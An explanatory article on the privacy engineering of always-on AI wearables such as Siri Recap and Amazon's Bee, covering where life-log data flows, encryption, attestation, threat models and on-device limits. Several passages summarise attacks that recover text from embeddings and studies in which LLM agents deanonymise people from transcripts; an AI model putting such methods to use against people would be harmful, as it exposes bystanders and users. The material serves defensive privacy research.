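# Privacy engineering for always-on personal AI devices: storing life logs on the device or in the cloud

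## What always-on AI devices record and where the data can go

Always-on personal AI devices are watches, wristbands, pendants and glasses that pick up speech, and sometimes images, around the wearer and turn them into searchable notes. The record that builds up over weeks and months is called a life log. It contains raw capture, which is the unprocessed audio, photos or video from the sensors, and derived data, which software computes from raw capture, such as transcripts, summaries and profiles. Manufacturers often use a single label, "on-device", "local" or "cloud", to describe a product's privacy. Buyers can't learn much from that label, because a conversation goes through about six steps between the microphone and the answer to a later question, and each step can happen in a different place.

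### The devices on sale

The Apple Watch Series 12 picks up nearby speech for two features. Siri Recap writes short notes on conversations, and Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text. Amazon's Bee captures conversations and turns them into summaries, to-dos and reminders. It comes as a wristband or clip (Bee Frontier) or as a card that sticks magnetically to a phone (Bee Eclipse). Park (2026) notes in *Meta’s New Smart Glasses Would Record You* that Meta's Ray-Ban glasses capture when the wearer presses a button or speaks a wake word.

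Siri Recap and Live Rewind reached developers on 3 November, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026), and Amazon (2026) announced the two new Bee devices in mid-October. The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a more far-reaching Meta prototype, which could take a photo every few seconds and sample audio all day. Meta says it would not store the raw footage, though metadata extracted from it could still be used to train AI. This would be secondary use, meaning the use of data for something other than the service the wearer asked for.

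Products called "always-on" don't necessarily record all the time. Bee has a microphone button, and its owner can set it to switch off after some minutes of silence. Siri Recap runs on a schedule, at chosen places, or when started manually. But with these products, the wearer doesn't decide sentence by sentence what to capture.

### From lifelogging cameras to AI wearables

The idea of life logging dates back to at least 1945, when the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a walnut-sized camera worn on the forehead and a desk that would hold all of a person's papers. Steve Mann built wearable cameras from around 1980 and in the 1990s sent live pictures from one to the web. In the early 2000s, Microsoft researchers made the SenseCam, a camera that hung from the neck and took a picture when its sensors detected a change or a timer ran out. Their colleague Gordon Bell tried to digitise his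 entire life in a project called MyLifeBits. The Narrative Clip, a small consumer camera of the 2010s, took a photo every 30 seconds.

A camera that takes a photo every 30 seconds produces 1,920 pictures in a sixteen-hour day, and hardly anybody wants to look through them. Lifelogging stayed a hobby largely because people could easily record their days but struggled to find anything in the recordings afterward. With speech recognition and large language models, software can now read the whole log and return a one-sentence answer.

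The first companies to sell personal AI devices did not all do well. *Bee Here Now* (Siegler, 2026) describes Humane's pin as far too complicated and Rabbit's device as a good demo and little else. It also lists the Friend pendant and Limitless, which Meta bought. Price mattered too. Humane's discontinued pin cost $499, and Rabbit's R1 cost $199, four times the price of the original Bee (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Smart glasses have found more buyers. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market research in which shipments of smart glasses without displays grew 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025.

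### One conversation, stage by stage

Suppose a wearer is waiting at a bus stop with a colleague, Dana. Dana mentions going into hospital on 14 March and asks the wearer to feed the cat. Behind them, two strangers are arguing about unpaid rent.

**Sensing.** The microphones turn sound into a stream of numbers. At 16,000 two-byte samples a second, a common rate in speech software, this produces about 115 megabytes an hour, or 1.8 gigabytes over sixteen waking hours. At this point the stream contains everything the microphones pick up, including strangers arguing nearby, in enough detail to recognise a speaker's voice or tell that someone is upset.

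The audio samples go into a **short buffer**, a small stretch of memory that the device keeps overwriting. Every design has one, because software needs at least a moment of sound to work on. Designs differ in how much the buffer holds and which other parts of the system can read it. On the Apple Watch, new audio continuously replaces old so that "audio doesn't accumulate", according to Apple's privacy paper, as quoted by 9to5Mac.

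A button can mislead people about when a device is recording. Apple says Live Rewind activates only when the wearer deliberately double-presses the watch's crown. But the press brings up words from the previous 15 seconds, so the audio must already have been captured in the buffer. The press only controls whether the wearer can read those words.

**Speech recognition.** Software turns the buffered sound into a transcript. An hour of unbroken talk at 150 words a minute makes 9,000 words, or around 50 kilobytes of text, so this step shrinks the data by a factor of roughly 2,000 and makes it much easier to store or send. The transcript no longer contains the voices, but it still includes Dana's hospital date.

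The transcript may also be wrong, and a misheard date in a life log looks the same as a correct one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, tried to transcribe recordings from EgoLife, a dataset in which six people filmed their lives for a week. They gave up because conversation was too sparse, and speech recognition too poor in everyday noise, to produce coherent transcripts.

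**Summary.** A language model reads the transcript and writes something like "Feed Dana's cat from 14 March (hospital stay)". The strangers probably drop out at this stage. Apple says Siri Recap uses signals such as how long and how intelligibly somebody speaks to favour the wearer's own conversation over those of passers-by. It doesn't label speakers, but a name spoken aloud can still end up in the summary, and Apple warns that its filters for sensitive information may miss some. Leaving strangers out of the summary, the last and smallest product of the chain, does not undo their capture.

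**Index.** For the wearer to find the note again, the software needs more than keyword search, since the later question may share no words with it. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, sound or image so that similar items get similar lists. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two will do to show the idea. Say the note about the cat becomes (0.9, 0.1), a note about an invoice becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the question "who needs help with a pet?" becomes (0.8, 0.2). A standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*:

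cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 0.99 between the question and the cat note and 0.35 between the question and the invoice, so the search returns the cat note.

Embedding data doesn't encrypt it, even though the result looks like gibberish. Anyone who has an embedding and the model that produced it can test guesses about the original by embedding them ("Dana is ill", "Dana is moving house") and seeing which is closest. Even a representation that can't be turned back into the original can reveal a lot. Apple says that when the watch identifies a song, it sends the music service Shazam an acoustic signature that can't be reversed into audio. Shazam uses the signature to identify the song, so it still learns what was playing.

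**Storage.** The system stores the transcript, summary and embeddings in a database, unless its designer chooses to discard some of them. Privacy and usefulness conflict sharply here. Zheng and colleagues tested several memory systems on about 3,500 questions about two simulated life logs, one covering a week and the other a year. A simple system that kept the original text and retrieved passages from it did better than the more elaborate ones, which condensed the text before storing it. Language models wrote the dialogues in both logs, so the text was much cleaner than a transcript of real audio would be. Still, the result gives a product team a reason to keep full transcripts.

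Apple's Siri Recap keeps a brief summary but no transcript. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026), based on two weeks of testing, concluded that the privacy safeguards limit its usefulness. By contrast, Amazon wrote in early 2026 that Bee draws its insights from months of conversations, emails and calendar entries.

**Later query.** In March the wearer asks, "What did I promise Dana?" The software embeds the question, retrieves the closest passages from the database, and gives them with the question to a language model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If the language model runs on a server, the passages leave the phone at this stage, weeks after they were recorded. A broad question, such as "How has Dana seemed lately?", can send out dozens of them.

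### Where each stage can run

The microphone has to be near the wearer, but every later stage can run on the wearable, on a paired phone, or on a company's server. Even the buffer can be remote, since a service that transcribes streaming audio holds a few seconds of it in its own memory. Gao and colleagues define smart glasses to include both those with computing and storage on the frame and those that connect to a phone, a PC or the cloud.

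Each of the six stages after sensing can run on the wearable, the phone or a server, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible layouts. Only one puts all six stages on a server, and 64 keep all six on the wearable and the phone, which is what "on-device processing" means when it describes a whole product. The other 664 are mixtures. Many would be impractical, but the products people can buy are among them. For Siri Recap, the watch captures, the iPhone transcribes and condenses, and an Apple server writes the finished summary. Live Rewind runs entirely on the watch and the phone until the wearer saves a snippet or asks Siri about it, and then the text also goes to Apple's servers.

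A company can also run the same processing stage on the device for one feature and on its servers for another. The iPhone transcribes speech itself for Siri Recap, but Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says that audio may go to Apple if users allow other apps to use speech recognition.

### Encryption, protected hardware and attestation

The privacy of data stored on a machine or sent between machines depends on who can read it. Encryption uses a key k to turn a readable message m into c = E(k, m), which looks like noise. Only someone with the right key can recover the message. The three common terms for encryption differ mainly in who has that key.

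*Encryption in transit* protects data as it travels between machines, such as from a phone to a server. Someone eavesdropping on the network can't read it. The receiving server has a key and decrypts everything, because it has to read the data to use it.

*Encryption at rest* protects stored data, but the storage operator may hold the keys. A thief who steals a disk cannot read the data on it. If the operator holds the keys, though, the readable data is still available to an employee with the right permissions, an intruder who has taken over that employee's account, or a court that orders the operator to produce it.

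*End-to-end encryption* uses keys that exist only on the user's devices. In messaging, the two ends are the sender's and recipient's phones, but in a life log they are usually one person's own devices, such as a phone and a laptop. The company that syncs the notes between them stores a file it cannot open. Apple says it syncs saved recaps this way for users who have two-factor authentication and a device passcode. Because the company's server can't decrypt the notes, it also can't summarise or search them in the ordinary way.

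Most of the difficulty in this field comes from processing data privately. Storing data without reading it is a solved problem, but ordinary software needs data in readable form to process it, and the device may be too small to run the best models itself.

One response is a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that the hardware isolates so that the rest of the system, including the operating system and the machine's administrator, cannot read what runs inside. The isolated part receives encrypted data, decrypts and processes it, and encrypts the result before sending it out. Apple's Secure Exclave is an isolated compartment of this general sort on the watch and the phone. *Audio Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026) quotes WIRED's description of it as an isolated buffer that the rest of the operating system cannot access. Server chips can offer similar isolation, which matters more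 there because the machine belongs to someone other than the user.

A phone can check that a distant server has such an environment, with the right program inside, through *attestation*, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The server's chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the fingerprint and a fresh encryption key, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The phone sends data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches a version it accepts, and it encrypts the data with that key so that only this environment can open it.

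Attestation proves only which program is running. Somebody still has to read the code to check that the program behaves well, and everybody has to trust the chip's maker.

Each of these tools changes the *trust boundary*, which separates the components that can access readable data from those that cannot. The operator's servers are inside the boundary when data is encrypted only in transit, and outside it when storage is end-to-end encrypted. A trusted execution environment puts only a small, verifiable part of a server inside the boundary.

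### Five questions inside the word "local"

People who call a device local usually mean something reassuring about all of it at once. They are running together where the data sits, where the processing happens, who holds the keys, how long the data lasts, and whom the device recorded. The answers can come apart completely, as they do for these two invented products:

| Question | Product sold as "local" | Product sold as "cloud" |
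|---|---|---|
| Where does the data sit? | On the phone | On the company's servers |
| Where does processing happen? | On the phone, except that queries go to a server in readable form | On the phone |
| Who holds the keys? | Nobody; the app leaves its files unencrypted | The wearer's devices only |
| How long does the data last? | Until the wearer deletes it | Seven days |
| Whom did the device record? | Everyone within earshot | Everyone within earshot |

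Both products are ordinary. The "cloud" product is more private on three of the five rows, and the two tie on the last row.

Company statements often answer one of the questions while seeming to answer several. Amazon says that Bee's audio is processed "in real time then deleted". This tells customers how long the audio is kept, but not whether it is processed on the wrist or in a data centre. It also covers only the raw audio, and the summaries are kept. Amazon also says that nobody but the customer, "not even Amazon or Bee", can open the transcripts and summaries unless the customer shares them. Such a promise can rest on encryption keys the company doesn't have or on rules for its staff, which the company can change far more easily than it can open a file without the key.

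Owners can sometimes check where processing happens. Apple lets users switch on a report that lists the requests their devices have sent to its Private Cloud Compute servers, including those that began on a watch. How long data is kept depends as much on settings as on design. For example, Siri Recap can delete a summary after up to seven days, but it keeps any summary the wearer saves.

None of the engineering described above addresses the people a device records besides its wearer. Dana and the two strangers at the bus stop have no account, no app and no key. Even if the life log never left one phone and was perfectly encrypted, the strangers would not know they were in it. *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud division, who says the new Bee devices' consent prompt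 and indicator light reach the wearer but not the people nearby. Amazon replied by pointing to the automatic shutoff and to reminders that users should ask permission.

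## Listing the data and the people it must be protected from

To protect Dana's hospital date, a designer has to know every place it ends up. In the bus-stop example, it passes through the audio buffer, the transcript, the summary and an embedding, and it may also be copied to a backup, a synced laptop or an error log. So the designer first needs to list everything the device creates, with each item's size, what somebody could learn from it and how long it lasts. The designer also needs a list of the people who might try to read the data, since a safeguard that stops a burglar can be useless against a spouse.

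### The size of a day

Uncompressed speech takes up 115.2 MB an hour, or 1.84 GB over a sixteen-hour day, but products usually compress audio before sending it anywhere. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable* (Tussa, Heredia and Roy, 2025) describes an ear-worn prototype that sends audio to the phone at 4 bits a sample instead of 16. That makes 28.8 MB an hour, or 461 MB a day, though the prototype's battery would last only about two hours with constant listening. A modern speech codec running at 24 kbit/s produces 10.8 MB an hour, or about 173 MB a day.

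The size of the transcript depends on how much people talk. Six hours of speech within earshot, at 150 words a minute, makes 54,000 words, or about 300 kilobytes, which is less than a five-hundredth of the size of the compressed audio. A year of such transcripts takes up about 110 megabytes, slightly less than one hour of raw audio.

Embeddings can take up more space than the text they represent. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested models that produce lists of 768 to 1,536 numbers. At four bytes a number, the longest list takes 6,144 bytes. If the software cuts the day's transcript into 200-word passages and embeds each one at that length, it produces 270 lists totaling 1.7 MB, more than five times the size of the transcript.

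The table combines these figures with three assumptions: a 300-kilobyte photo every 30 seconds, 30 summaries of 100 words each, and a 50-byte record of time and place every minute.

| Item | Size for a 16-hour day | What a reader could learn | Shortest lifetime that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw audio | 1.84 GB | Words, voices, mood, background sounds | Until the device compresses or transcribes it |
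| Compressed audio | 173 MB | Nearly the same | Until software transcribes it |
| Photos | 576 MB | Faces, rooms, screens, documents | Until software describes them |
| Transcript | 300 kB | Everything said, in searchable form | Until a summary exists |
| Summaries | 17 kB | Main events, plans and promises | As long as the wearer finds them useful |
| Embeddings | 1.7 MB | Topics, and sometimes exact wording | As long as the text they index |
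| Times and places | 48 kB | Routine, home, workplace | Until the summary includes them |
| Encryption keys | Under 1 kB | Everything they unlock | As long as the data they unlock |

The list for a real product has more rows than this. For Siri Recap, the watch deletes its audio after passing it to the phone. If the phone is out of range for too long, the keys expire and the watch deletes the encrypted audio, according to *Siri Recap* (Nicolas, 2026). The phone sends Apple's servers a condensed transcript less than half the length of the original. Apple says that "some contextual information" goes with it, which Nicolas says can include calendar data, whatever media is playing, and a rough place such as home, school or a supermarket. Live Rewind's text disappears about 30 seconds after the watch display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

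Designers easily forget this kind of accompanying data. Magid (2025), in *AppleStorm*, found that Siri sent Apple information about installed and active apps, as well as the names of recordings. According to CyberScoop, Siri reported which weather apps were on the device when asked about the weather, and sent the device's location with every request, whether or not it was relevant. These findings concern Siri as it was in 2025, but any assistant could send similar data, and a list of installed apps may include one for managing diabetes or meeting other gay men.

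Over a connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, a day of raw audio takes about 25 minutes to send, the compressed audio a little over two minutes, and the transcript a quarter of a second. A company with a million wearers would have to store another 173 terabytes every day to keep the compressed audio, but only 0.3 terabytes to keep the transcripts. A promise to delete audio therefore costs the company little and probably saves it money. Deleting the transcripts brings no such saving, though they are the part that anyone can search. The company has a reason to keep them, because Zheng and colleagues found that memory systems answer better from full text. Text is also easier to take unnoticed. Somebody watching a phone's network traffic might spot a daily upload of 173 MB but miss one of 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many web pages.

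### Recovering text from embeddings

Some systems delete the text and keep only its embeddings because people can't read these lists of numbers directly, but researchers have worked for years on recovering text from them. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) traces this work back to Song and Raghunathan, who recovered the words of a text but not their order.

John Morris and colleagues made a big advance in 2023 with the vec2text method. An attacker first collects many public texts, embeds them, and trains a language model to guess a text from its embedding. The first guess is usually only roughly right, so a second model embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and rewrites the guess to bring the two closer. After several rounds, the best version of the attack exactly recovered 92% of inputs that were 32 tokens (roughly 24 words) long.

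Elaasar and Lopes ran this attack on newer commercial models from OpenAI and Mistral and on an older open one. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and allowed up to five rounds of correction. Against OpenAI's model, the attack recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring differences in capitalization and stray spaces. For Mistral's model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, which a small criminal group could easily manage.

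These numbers don't apply directly to a life log. The tested texts were sixty to eighty characters long, about a dozen words, and many of the health prompts follow a pattern ("What are the symptoms of...") that a language model could partly guess without the embedding. The study did not test how well an attacker could do by such guessing alone. It also did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which would be the most relevant measure for an entry like "Dana, hospital, 14 March". A 200-word passage embedded in the same 1,536 numbers should be harder to recover word for word, but a product that embeds every sentence separately comes much closer to the test conditions.

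Most search systems store text alongside its embeddings, so someone who steals the database doesn't need to reconstruct the text from the embeddings. Reconstruction matters where a company protects the two differently, for example by encrypting transcripts but leaving the embeddings readable so that its server can search them. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the same access rules and retention periods as the text they came from, and it's hard to see a good argument against that.

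Adding a little random noise to protect the embeddings barely affects search, but an attacker may be able to remove it. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains a program to do this using only noisy embeddings, then recovers text from the result. Attacks have also become easier to set up. Zero2Text, described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), needs no training and no leaked examples, only the ability to send text to the same embedding model. Keeping the model secret would block that attack, but if the model runs on the wearer's phone, an attacker can run it on their own phone too.

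### Inferring traits from voice and video

Recordings also contain information that nobody said aloud. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 AI models that accept audio could infer a speaker's age, gender, income and five other traits from 22,064 clips, mostly from public lectures. The nine open models averaged 92.89% on gender but scored much lower on every other trait, including 31% on age and 26% on income.

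One model scored 61% on income but only 8% on social stratum. The two should go together, so the 61% is hard to take at face value. The study provides stronger evidence that a voice reveals gender than that it reveals income.

Background noise may add to what speech reveals about a person. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, listed twelve traits that a snoop might want to learn, including habits and occupation, and treated both speech and household sounds as clues. They had a language model question an audio model, which was good at detecting sounds but poor at interpreting them, about each recording. This worked better than either model alone. But one of their two test sets consisted of characters from television dramas, whose traits are probably easier to infer than those of real people.

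Video from a wearable camera can reveal personal details about the wearer, even when little of them is visible apart from their hands. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 9,000 first-person clips. The best off-the-shelf models got the wearer's gender right 73% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the most common answer. They scored 65% on race, compared with 54% for guessing this way, but their 80% on age group was barely better than the 79% from guessing.

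Matching was far more successful. After further training on similar video, a model given one clip could pick out another by the same wearer 81% of the time, compared with under 1% by chance. On a second collection, which people filmed at home, its accuracy was 72%. Some of that accuracy may come from recognising the room instead of the person. This hardly matters for a life log, because clips uploaded under a false name would still show the wearer's home and could be matched that way.

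### Does deleting the audio remove the risk?

Apple says of its watch features that there is "no recording to share, forward, or produce". This protects people because without the audio nobody can replay a quarrel, copy a voice or listen for signs of illness. Keeping no audio also removes the leak that the HearSay study measured, since the models did worse than random guessing when given only transcripts of the same clips. Apple's shortened text protects people further by leaving out filler words and hints of tone.

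What people said is still there, and it tends to identify them. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how well AI agents with web search can identify the speaker in a transcript that contains no names. They chose 822 real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and had public web pages, and had a language model write an interview with each one about their work. They removed personal names and other direct identifiers, then asked agents to find out who was speaking. The five best set-ups named 47% to 48% of the people correctly. For six of the set-ups, 89% to 97% of confident answers were correct.

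Wen and Li tested stronger redaction by masking every named organisation, place and title in a sample of the transcripts that agents had identified. At least one agent still found the right person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with false ones halved average accuracy, but a life log full of false details is useless to its owner.

These people had a public presence, and a model had written their interviews around facts from their web pages, which probably made them easier to identify. When the same researchers went through 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymised form, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News from their posts, with names and links removed, but they too say that these profiles were easier than most.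 They believe they also identified 9 of the 33 scientists in the Anthropic interviews who had talked about their past research.

So for an ordinary person and a short transcript, the risk of identification today may be only a few percent. But a life log is much longer. The speaker in each AgentDoxx interview contributes about 800 words, while the 54,000-word day in the table has nearly 70 times as many, and the log grows every day. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile, so an attacker with a stolen database of transcripts could afford to try to identify every customer in it. Identification isn't an obstacle for most of a life log's adversaries, such as the wearer's partner, who already knows whose log it is.

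Deleting the audio also removes the evidence of transcription errors, a drawback companies rarely mention. If the software mishears "I didn't take the money", only the recording could prove the transcript wrong.

### Who might want to read the log

The people who can get at a life log differ mainly in the access they start with. A thief has the device but may not have the passcode. A partner or housemate may well know the passcode, can pick up the phone every evening, and wants to read the very conversations that the log records. Malware, or hostile software on the phone, doesn't need the passcode because it can read the log once the wearer has unlocked it. In 2024, researchers showed that malware could read the database of Microsoft's Windows Recall, which regularly takes screenshots of a PC.

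Others could reach the data through the company. Employees and contractors may have permission to view it, and contractors have reviewed footage from smart glasses. An outside intruder could steal an employee's access or break into the servers. The cloud host, often a separate firm that rents out the machines, controls the hardware the service runs on.

A court or the police can order the company to hand over the data it holds, and can also seek access to the wearer's phone. A future owner needs no order, because whoever buys the company gets its stored data, its keys and the power to change its app. After a sale like Meta's purchase of Limitless, people who chose a small start-up because they didn't trust a large advertising firm can become that firm's customers.

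The last adversary is the wearer, who has a searchable copy of Dana's medical plans. Every lock on the log protects it on the wearer's behalf, not Dana's. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), a blog post by someone who extracts data from Apple devices professionally, praises the engineering but objects that people near a watch running Siri Recap get no consent step and no visible sign.

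Bystanders seem to see it this way. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 bystanders in China. Bystanders wanted more control over sharing, and more say before recording starts, than wearers were willing to give them. In sensitive settings, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would act to protect themselves. People don't always do what they say they will in a survey, and this one asked about cameras. A microphone on the wrist might provoke less reaction, and it is also harder to notice.

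### What four safeguards stop

The next table shows how well each of four safeguards, used alone, protects against the nine adversaries. Local processing means the whole log stays on the wearer's devices. End-to-end encryption covers the copies in the cloud. Short retention means every copy, including embeddings, is deleted after seven days. With attested cloud processing, the phone sends readable data only to a server environment whose software it has checked and which keeps nothing afterward. The marks assume each safeguard works as designed.

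| Adversary | Local processing | End-to-end encryption | Short retention | Attested cloud processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | **No:** the log is on the stolen phone | **No:** the keys are on the phone too | **Limits:** the thief gets a week at most | **No:** the thief has the phone, not the server |
| Partner or housemate | **No:** the passcode opens the log | **No:** the unlocked phone decrypts it | **Limits:** older days are gone, but they can look every week | **No:** the answers appear on the same phone |
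| Malware on the phone | **No:** it runs where the data is | **No:** it reads the data after decryption | **Limits:** it misses the past but can copy each new day | **No:** it reads the text before the phone sends it |
| Employee or contractor | **Stops:** the company receives nothing | **Limits:** stored files are unreadable, data in processing is not | **Limits:** there are fewer days to look through | **Limits:** it hides data in processing, not stored copies |
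| Outside intruder | **Stops:** the company has no logs to steal | **Limits:** stolen files are useless, but the intruder can watch processing | **Limits:** one break-in yields a week | **Limits:** processing is closed to the intruder, storage may not be |
| Cloud host | **Stops:** nothing reaches its machines | **Limits:** it sees file sizes and dates, and any data in processing | **No:** it can copy data on arrival | **Limits:** the chip hides data in processing, barring physical attacks |
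| Court or police | **Limits:** the company has nothing, but police can seize the phone | **Limits:** the company can hand over only unreadable files | **Limits:** old data is gone, unless an order to keep it came first | **Limits:** the server keeps nothing, but stored copies remain |
| Future owner | **Limits:** it gets no logs but can make the app upload them | **Limits:** it gets unreadable files but controls the app | **Limits:** it gets a week of data but can extend the period | **Limits:** phones reject changed server software until the owner updates the app |
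| Wearer, as a bystander sees it | **No:** the wearer owns the hardware | **No:** the wearer holds the keys | **Limits:** old talk disappears unless the wearer saves it | **No:** the wearer receives the results |

Only three of the 36 marks are "Stops", and all three are for local processing. Local processing does not protect against the thief, the partner or the malware, and it gives them more to find because the whole log is on one phone. A designer who chooses it has to put the effort saved on servers into protecting the phone.

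Combining protections removes some of their limits. End-to-end encryption doesn't protect data while a server processes it, and attested processing doesn't protect data in storage, so a product with both can shut out a curious employee almost as well as one that never sends anything. No combination shuts out a partner who knows the passcode. Short retention is the only one of the four measures that helps at all in that case, but it also reduces the value of a life log the most.

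The threats in the table are not equally likely, either. Few wearers will give a cloud host reason to attack its own hardware, but many live with someone who might try to read their logs.

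## Deciding how much processing can run on the device

Of the four safeguards compared above, only local processing completely blocked anyone from accessing the data, so designers have good reason to run as many steps as possible on the wearable or the phone. The hardware limits how many can run there. A pendant or an earbud stores very little energy and can't get hot because it sits against the skin. The phone has a battery dozens of times larger, but it still can't run the biggest models.

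### Battery, heat and memory

To estimate how long a wearable will last, divide the energy in its battery by the power it draws on average:

hours of use = battery energy (mWh) / average power (mW)

Battery makers usually quote capacity in milliamp-hours (mAh), and multiplying that by the voltage gives the energy. A 100 mAh battery at 3.7 volts holds 370 mWh. If the device draws 30 mW on average, the battery lasts 370 / 30 = 12.3 hours. To last a sixteen-hour waking day, the device must average 23 mW or less.

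The ear-worn prototype that Tussa and colleagues built misses that target by a wide margin. Its 200 mAh battery is twice as big, but the device draws 80 to 100 mA (roughly 300 to 370 mW) just listening for its wake word, which explains the two-hour battery life mentioned earlier. To last 24 hours, it could average only about 8 mA, but the board uses around 25 mA even with its radio on standby.

Listening drains the battery more than answering questions does. The prototype draws 400 to 450 milliamps when the camera, radio and speaker are all running, but only for a few seconds. A five-second answer uses about as much energy as 24 seconds of listening. Listening uses so much energy partly because the software examines a one-second stretch of sound every half-second. In tests on a comparable chip, each examination took 370 milliseconds, which would keep the processor busy about three-quarters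 of the time. Converting the sound into a form the neural network could use took 361 of those milliseconds. A chip with dedicated circuits for this conversion would probably save far more power than a better network.

Commercial devices reportedly last much longer. *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (Rao, 2026) reports up to 21 days of battery life for Amazon's new Bee devices. A 370 mWh battery would last that long only if the device averaged 0.73 mW. Even a battery several times larger would leave little power for recording and transmitting, so the figure probably describes a device that is idle most of the time.

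Nearly all the energy a wearable draws from its battery becomes heat next to the skin. *VueBuds* (Kim, Moudgalya and colleagues, 2026) cites an engineering simulation in which a wearable could give off up to 1.75 watts before the skin beneath it reached 43°C, the threshold for damage. The paper's camera earbuds use at most 0.065 watts. Tussa and colleagues' prototype reaches about 1.5 to 1.7 watts while answering, which is close to the simulated limit, although the answers are short and the safe limit depends on a device's size and shape. A phone's processor can draw several watts when it runs a language model, so a designer couldn't simply put one in an earbud and add a bigger battery.

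Memory rules out large models too. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and the space they take up is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Engineers often quantize a model, rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 4, which saves three-quarters of the space but loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, a language model with a billion parameters needs half a gigabyte, and one with 7 billion needs 3.5 gigabytes. The ear-worn prototype's wake-word detector takes up 52 kilobytes, about a ten-thousandth of the space the smaller language model needs.

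A model's size also limits its speed. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read almost every parameter from memory. If a phone can read 50 gigabytes a second, the half-gigabyte model can produce at most 100 tokens a second and the 3.5-gigabyte model about 14. A model that barely fits on a phone may therefore be too slow for conversation.

### Dividing the work between wearable, phone and server

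Because of these limits, most designers divide the work in a similar way. The wearable senses and filters, the phone transcribes and runs a small model, and a server does the heavier reasoning. Filtering on the wearable protects privacy and also saves power, because radios use a lot of it. Tussa and colleagues' board draws 50 to 60 milliamps when recording audio, and 80 to 100 when Wi-Fi or Bluetooth is also on.

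Amazon's Echo speakers use a wake word to limit what audio they send to the cloud. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the speaker detects the word on the device and by default streams audio only after hearing it or after somebody presses a button. A more powerful program in the cloud then checks the same audio, and if it doesn't find the wake word, Alexa ends the stream. This catches many of the on-device detector's mistakes, but by then Amazon has already received a short piece of somebody's conversation.

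A life log can't filter so strictly, since it is supposed to record remarks that aren't addressed to it. It can still drop silence and background noise. In the earlier example of six hours of speech in a sixteen-hour day, this would remove about 60% of the audio without losing any conversation.

At the other extreme, a system can send nearly everything to a server. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to Google's Gemini model through a phone app, which forwards the sound and about one compressed picture a second. Gemini processes the audio directly instead of a transcript, so it can respond to tone of voice. It can also pass tasks to a separate AI agent, such as adding a product to a shopping basket. The drawback is that Google's servers receive the raw capture, including the voices of people nearby.

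Continuous streaming also strains batteries, which is partly why the app has an audio-only mode. Four of the researchers used the system, which its makers call always-on, in their own lives for a total of 25.8 hours over 55 person-days, or about 28 minutes per person per day.

### An ear-worn assistant that runs its models on a phone

Tussa and colleagues aimed to run every step on hardware the wearer owns. Their device weighs about 30 grams, hooks over the ear like a pencil, and contains a camera, a microphone, a speaker and a small processor. It recognises the phrase "hey dotty" by itself, then sends the spoken question, and a photo if the question needs one, to an iPhone over Wi-Fi.

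The phone does the rest without contacting a server. Apple's speech recogniser turns the question into text, and a simple classifier sorts it by type in tens of milliseconds. Questions about the surroundings go to FastVLM, a compact model that interprets images. Other questions go to Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters. The phone then turns the answer into speech and sends it back to the earpiece. On an iPhone 14, the whole exchange usually took two to three seconds.

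The wake-word detector was the weakest part the team measured. It sorted sounds into the wake phrase "hey dotty", similar phrases, other speech and noise, and got 73.9% right on recordings held back from training. Most of its errors were confusions between "hey dotty" and near-rhymes such as "hey dobby". The training voices were synthetic, although the team played them aloud and recorded them through the device's microphone.

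Even a small error rate matters in a detector that runs all day. Over sixteen hours it would make about 115,000 decisions, so one false alarm in every thousand would start about 115 unwanted recordings. The team sensibly tuned it to reduce false alarms even if it misses some genuine requests, because the wearer can always repeat the phrase.

Two to three seconds is fast enough for occasional questions. But the tests were short and mostly internal, used one class of phone, and did not measure how often the answers were right. The prototype also has no working long-term memory, so it shows that a phone can answer questions about the present moment, which is much easier than searching a year of conversations.

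A more serious limit for a life log is that the app runs its larger models only while it is open on the phone's screen, because iOS restricts background use of the graphics processor. A wearer won't keep one app open all day. Apple writes the operating system and can make exceptions for its own features, which gives it an advantage over outside companies that want to process a life log on an iPhone.

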